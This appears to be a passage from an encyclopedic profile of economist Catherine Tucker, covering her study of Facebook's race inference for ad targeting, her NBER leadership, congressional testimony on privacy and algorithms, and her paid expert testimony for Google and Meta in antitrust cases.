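In *Algorithmic Bias and Historical Injustice*, Matthew, Miller and Tucker (2024) studied a real case of repurposing. Facebook inferred users' "ethnic affinity" from the pages and posts they engaged with, without asking about their race, and for a time let advertisers use it to choose their audience.

In August 2017 the researchers bought ads for a government webpage about federal jobs. They aimed separate campaigns at users in their twenties whom Facebook had labeled African American, Asian American or Hispanic, and at users with none of these labels. The ads reached over 531,000 people in 192 local media markets. Each campaign reached more people in places where the Census counted more members of the matching group, so Facebook could evidently estimate race fairly well without asking users.

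The ads for the African American group reached more people, relative to the local Black population, in states where slavery was legal in 1861 than in other states. There was no such difference for the other groups. Unlike in the job-ad study, price did not explain the difference, because these users were no cheaper to reach in the former slave states.

They then compared Facebook's own audience estimates, collected in 2019, with the Census. In the former slave states, Facebook's estimate of the African American audience was 34% larger than the Census count of Black residents of the same age and sex. In the other states it was 12% smaller. The gap is exaggerated because the authors counted zero where Facebook gave no estimate, which happened more often outside the former slave states. Without the ethnic filter, Facebook's estimates matched the Census in both groups of states.

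The authors' explanation is that a group is easier to recognize where it makes up more of the population, because its members are then more likely to share distinctive tastes. Once they controlled for the Black share of each market's population, the difference between the two groups of states disappeared. This evidence is suggestive at best, because only the former slave states had markets where that share was above 20%, so the data can't fully separate the effect of population share from the effects of those states' other characteristics.

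They conclude that the algorithm was "better at identifying Black users" in the former slave states. But counts as high as 134% of a population suggest that it also mislabeled some users as Black, unless many people had more than one account. Without users' own statements of their race, the authors can't tell how much of the difference comes from finding more Black users and how much from mislabeling others.

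Facebook relied on some obvious clues to race. WaveBuilder, a hair-care brand for a style that mostly Black men wear, was 212 times as popular among young Black-affinity men as among users overall. Other clues, such as Irish Spring soap and the Champs Sports chain, were not obvious, so a regulator who wanted to remove every clue to race from the data would have trouble even listing them.

Matthew and colleagues therefore warn against relying on rules that keep race out of the data. A company can still sort people by race, while an auditor looking for discrimination has to use guesses whose accuracy varies by place. They point to American mortgage law, which requires lenders to report data on protected groups, as a better model. But the study shows only that a platform can get around missing data, not how many companies would do so, and the researchers concede that hiding race might still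 make discrimination less tempting or more expensive.

### The NBER group

By then Tucker was also helping to decide what other economists in the field worked on. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, which is separate from MIT's Sloan School, had helped the NBER start a working group on digitization in 2010 and another on AI in 2017. Tucker helped lead the first, and Goldfarb helped lead the second. In 2023 the foundation gave $974,520 to merge them.

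The Sloan Foundation (2023) explained that the two groups increasingly involved the same people, problems and principles. It also said frankly that it could not go on funding both. The merged group had three themes for its first three years:

- how digital technologies affect the nature of work
- political economy, including surveillance, media and protest
- how competition and innovation in digital technology affect each other

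It also runs workshops for PhD students, many of whose departments had no expert of their own when the original groups began.

MIT Sloan calls Tucker the director of the NBER program, while the NBER's project page lists her as principal investigator and Goldfarb as co-principal investigator. These titles are compatible, since a principal investigator is responsible for a research grant. The two also edited an NBER book, *The economics of privacy* (Goldfarb and Tucker, 2024).

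### Copyright and generative AI

Tucker was among the economists who contributed to a report on the economics of AI and copyright, which the US Copyright Office published in February 2025. The report sets out questions for researchers and does not recommend a policy. Two of its main issues are how far AI output competes with human work and what would happen if developers had to pay for the works they use to train their models.

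Tucker and Goldfarb had covered an earlier version of this problem in a survey. Most of the studies they reviewed found that free online copying reduced income from music, films and books. Yet by two measures the quality of new music stopped falling after free copying arrived in 1999, apparently because recording and distributing it had become cheaper. Stricter copyright also made it harder for people to build on older work. AI may likewise reduce both creators' income and their costs. The comparison is limited, though, because file sharing spread copies of existing songs, while a generative model can produce new ones that compete with them.

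Tucker has also studied whether generative AI can help people lose weight. According to a summary of press coverage on her MIT Sloan page, she and a coauthor compared people who got personalized, real-time diet suggestions from AI with a control group without it. The AI users lost significantly more weight and had a larger fall in body mass index. The summary includes no figures or details of how the researchers assigned people to the groups. "Significantly" may mean only that the difference was unlikely to be due to chance, so it could be too small to matter to a dieter. If people chose whether to use the AI, those who did may have been more determined to lose weight.

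## Testimony to Congress and paid work as an expert witness

Tucker has testified twice before the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, on online privacy in 2011 and on algorithms in 2017. She has also worked as an expert witness in lawsuits. Expert witnesses give courts opinions within their field and are usually paid by one side.

### Privacy and algorithms in the House

The first hearing, on September 15, 2011, was titled "Internet Privacy: The Impact and Burden of EU Regulation", which was not neutral wording. Its official record is the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Internet Privacy* (2012).

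Tucker used her five minutes to discuss her study with Goldfarb of European ads. She told members that the EU's privacy directive was associated with a 65% drop in the effectiveness of online ads. She also cited NetChoice, a trade association of online businesses, which had used her estimates to project that similar rules could cost American companies $33 billion over five years. She and Goldfarb had called their own spending projections worst cases, but she did not repeat that caution in her oral statement.

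She also described her data as coming from randomized trials, the "gold standard" of social science. The trials randomized who saw each ad, but not which countries adopted the directive or when.

G.K. Butterfield, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, complained that opponents of privacy legislation were using the study to justify their position. He summarized it as showing that ads that were "not very effective to begin with" had become even less so. He was right that the ads had small effects, though a small effect can still be worth paying for when ads are cheap. Peter Swire, a law professor who had been President Clinton's chief counselor for privacy, called the research "incredibly useful." But he pointed out that advertisers could target people even better if they read everyone's email, so the effectiveness of ads can't be the only test of a privacy rule.

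Tucker's answers to questions were more favorable to regulation than her opening statement. She described a separate study of Facebook, in which people became much more willing to click on personalized ads after the site gave them more control over their information. She wanted research into rules that could benefit both firms and consumers. She also said Europe's laws had hurt small firms most, because legal advice is expensive and little-known websites have trouble getting visitors' consent. That is plausible, but her ad study compared types of ads and websites, not large and small firms.

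The Regulatory Review's *House Holds Hearing on the Impact of an EU Privacy Regulation* reported that Tucker advocated a lighter approach than Europe's. She did not endorse a particular bill in her oral testimony.

The second hearing, on November 29, 2017, was a joint session of two subcommittees, published as the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Algorithms* (2018). In her written statement, Tucker (2017) began with the job-ad study. Besides doubting that publishing the algorithm's code would have helped, she made two further points:

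- Correcting the imbalance could have costs. People may want women to see as many job ads as men without caring whether both see as many ads for shoes, and it is hard to write a rule that separates the two.
- The same thing may happen offline, if employers avoid magazines with many female readers because advertising in them costs more. Nobody would notice, because nobody measures it.

She warned that this was one ad and one case. But she stated the price explanation as a finding, though the published paper was more cautious.

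The rest of the statement was about privacy. She cited her work on European ads and hospital records as evidence that restricting data has drawbacks, and said these had to be weighed against the benefits to consumers. She said rules seemed to work better when they gave people a sense of control, which she called "welfare-enhancing". Her evidence was how people responded to personalized ads and genetic testing, but people can click on more ads without being better off. She said the MIT pizza experiment could mean either that people care less about privacy than they say or that, if even MIT students act so inconsistently, consumers need more protection.

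Her main advice to Congress was to treat different kinds of data differently. She proposed asking whether the data could hurt someone economically, for how long, and whether it could also hurt others. The last two questions correspond to persistence and spillovers in her 2019 chapter on AI. Genetic data was again her example of risky data, since she could lose a job or insurance because of it. If a company learns that she has been looking at flowers for her mother, the worst likely result is a few weeks of flower ads. She again endorsed no bill, and she did not say which data should get which protection.

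### What an economist does in court

In an antitrust case, an economist usually has to say which market a company competes in, whether it has monopoly power there, and what would have happened without the disputed conduct. Lawyers call this last scenario the "but-for" world.

To define a market, economists imagine one firm controlling a whole group of products. If that firm would make the most profit by charging about 5% more than the competitive price, the group is a market. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's ruling in *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025) uses the example of pencils. If raising the price of pencils would lose money because too many people would switch to pens, pens belong in the market too. For a free app, the equivalent of a price rise is making the app worse, for instance by filling it with ads.

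In a class action, where a few people sue on behalf of many, the economist may also have to say whether the same evidence can prove harm to everyone. In a privacy case, the two sides often dispute whether people lost anything of monetary value. Judges can exclude an expert's opinion as unreliable, and this sometimes decides the case.

### Epic v. Google

Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, accused Google of monopolizing Android app distribution and in-app payment processing. Tucker testified for Google in November 2023. The Verge reported in *Google's second economist believes Google doesn't have monopoly power at all* that she said Google competes with Apple and others to bring developers and app users together, that the geographic market is the United States, and that Google has no monopoly power in that market.

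The third conclusion depends largely on the first two. Google's share looks far smaller if the market includes Apple's store, especially in the United States, where iPhones are unusually popular. Tucker accused Epic of splitting one easily understood market into "lots of little things". Epic replied that someone with an Android phone can't install apps from Apple's store, and that few people would buy a new phone because an app had become slightly more expensive.

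In December 2023 the jury found for Epic. It decided that Google had monopolies in Android app distribution and Android billing, and that the markets covered the whole world except China. The jury thus rejected all three of Tucker's conclusions. A federal appeals court upheld the verdict in July 2025. Jurors don't give reasons, so we can't tell how much weight they gave her evidence.

### FTC v. Meta

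The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, sued Facebook, now called Meta, in 2020. It claimed the company had a monopoly in "personal social networking", meaning apps for keeping up with friends and family, and had protected that monopoly by buying Instagram and WhatsApp.

Tucker testified for Meta on May 19 and 20, 2025. Chris May (2025) reported in *Monopolists' products can be superior, Meta expert says at US FTC trial* that she criticized the FTC's expert, Scott Hemphill, for ignoring the strong competition Meta faces for advertisers. "In the end, the money that Meta makes comes from advertising," she said. She attributed that business's success to innovation rather than to users' need to keep up with friends. In Hemphill's view, Meta had shown users a growing share of ads over the past decade and earned record profits as a result. The FTC argued that this amounted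 to a price increase.

Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta on November 18, 2025. Analysis Group, the consulting firm whose staff supported Tucker's work on the case, says in *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* that he relied "heavily" on her testimony. The firm has an interest in presenting her testimony as influential.

The ruling partly supports this. Boasberg cites the trial transcript by date and page, not by witness, but several of his citations on advertising match the sessions in which Tucker testified. He listed several possible reasons for Meta's high profits, including technology that helps advertisers find the right customers, good management, and risky investments that paid off, and he faulted the FTC for not ruling them out. He did not find that better advertising had caused the profits.

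He went further on the number of ads, finding that the ads had become more relevant and less annoying. He reasoned that Meta would always have shown as many ads as it profitably could, so it could show more only once the ads had improved. He also relied on internal Meta documents, executives' testimony and figures showing that more people were buying things through the ads.

But the FTC lost mainly because Boasberg decided that TikTok and YouTube compete with Meta's apps. His best evidence came from other experts' experiments on what people do when they can't use one of the apps. Big Tech on Trial's *Lies, Damned Lies, and Statistics* calls Dennis Carlton, not Tucker, Meta's main economist. The word "heavily" is fair for the sections on advertising, but not for the case as a whole.

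Clement Mulock, writing for ProMarket, disputes the ruling. He argues that Meta may already have been showing more ads than a competitive market would allow, and notes that ads rose from 0.5% of Instagram Stories in early 2017 to 19.5% in mid-2022. The starting figure is a poor benchmark, since Stories was then less than a year old and Meta had barely begun to sell ads in it. His broader point, that ads can improve while a company with captive users still shows too many of them, is stronger.

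The Federal Trade Commission appealed in January 2026. In its May brief, the agency argued that Boasberg should have asked whether Meta had a monopoly when the FTC sued, not at the time of the trial, according to Law360's *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc*. MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026) reported in October that the agency was still asking the appeals court to reinstate the case.

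### Klein v. Meta

In *Klein*, two groups sued Meta before Judge James Donato, who had also presided over Epic v. Google. Tucker was Meta's expert against both.

The first group were Facebook users, who said that Meta had gained its power by misleading people about privacy. They wanted to represent everyone who used Facebook between December 2016 and December 2020. According to WilmerHale (2025), Meta's law firm, the users' expert argued that Facebook would have had to pay each user $5 a month under honest competition. PYMNTS reported that they were seeking $240 each, which equals four years of those payments.

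According to Analysis Group's *Maximilian Klein, et al. v. Meta Platforms, Inc. (user plaintiffs)*, Tucker replied that platforms compete through better content and features, not by paying users. She added that the expert's method relied on unsupported assumptions and could not show harm to the whole class.

Donato agreed with this in substance. In January 2025 he excluded the users' expert and refused to let the case proceed as a class action. He wrote that the expert "never explains" why Meta would respond to competition only with payments and not with better products. Analysis Group says he cited Tucker's submission. Independent reports confirm that he rejected the theory, but not that she persuaded him. He had already said at an October 2024 hearing that the users' damages theory wasn't "plausible", according to Law360's *Klein et al v. Meta Platforms, Inc*.

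The remaining users lost on September 29, 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Wins Summary Judgment in Facebook User Antitrust Lawsuit* (2025) quoted Donato as finding "too great an analytical gap" between the facts and their expert's testimony. The users have appealed, arguing that he decided a question that belonged to a jury. Law360 reported that they were still pressing the appeal in June 2026.

The second group were advertisers, who say that Meta's monopoly made them pay 30.1% too much for ads. Their case tests Tucker's argument from the FTC trial more directly, because whether Meta faces strong competition for advertisers was a side issue there but is central here. In June 2025 Donato questioned her and the advertisers' economist, Michael Williams, together and let them debate the answers. Swift (2025) reported in *Economists for Meta, advertisers debate social media ad definitions in US court*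 that they disagreed sharply over how to define the market and how Williams had estimated the overcharge. After the users' defeat that fall, PYMNTS reported that Donato had not yet decided whether the advertisers could sue as a class.

### Fees and conflicts of interest

According to The Verge, Tucker said at the start of her testimony in Epic v. Google that she was charging $1,400 an hour plus a percentage of her staff's billings. She also said that Google had last funded her research group 11 years earlier, around 2012.

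Meta has repeatedly used her as an expert, including in the FTC and *Klein* cases and in a suit over fake Facebook accounts. In that suit, she criticized the other side's damages method, according to Analysis Group's *dotStrategy, Co., Individually and On Behalf of All Other Similarly Situated*. Her profile, Analysis Group's *Catherine E. Tucker*, lists work outside the technology industry, including cases about batteries, health insurance and hotels. It also mentions her work on "many pivotal disputes surrounding AI" but names none.

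Critics worry that technology companies' money affects what academics study and conclude. In 2017 the Campaign for Accountability, a watchdog group, counted more than 300 papers on policy questions important to Google that had some link to its funding, often undisclosed. Google called the count misleading because it included indirect support, and noted that its rival Oracle funded the group.

Money can distort the debate even if every expert is honest, because a company can hire an economist whose published views already suit it. Tucker's research does not consistently favor her clients. Her 2024 paper with Matthew and Miller, on how Facebook guessed users' race, is unflattering to Facebook, but her explanation of the job-ad result is convenient for the company because it attributes the result to advertisers' bids. Neither paper shows whether the fees have had any effect.

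The usual safeguards for paid testimony are disclosure, cross-examination and peer review. A jury learns from disclosure that an expert has a financial interest, but not how much to discount the opinion. Cross-examination can be more revealing. May reported that an FTC lawyer at the Meta trial confronted John List, another of Meta's economists, with his own book, in which he had written that users are "almost shackled to these platforms".

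Unlike Tucker's journal articles, expert reports don't go through peer review before they reach a court. The other side's economist scrutinizes them instead, with access to much of the same evidence and a financial interest of their own. Outside researchers often can't check the reports because courts keep companies' confidential data under seal.
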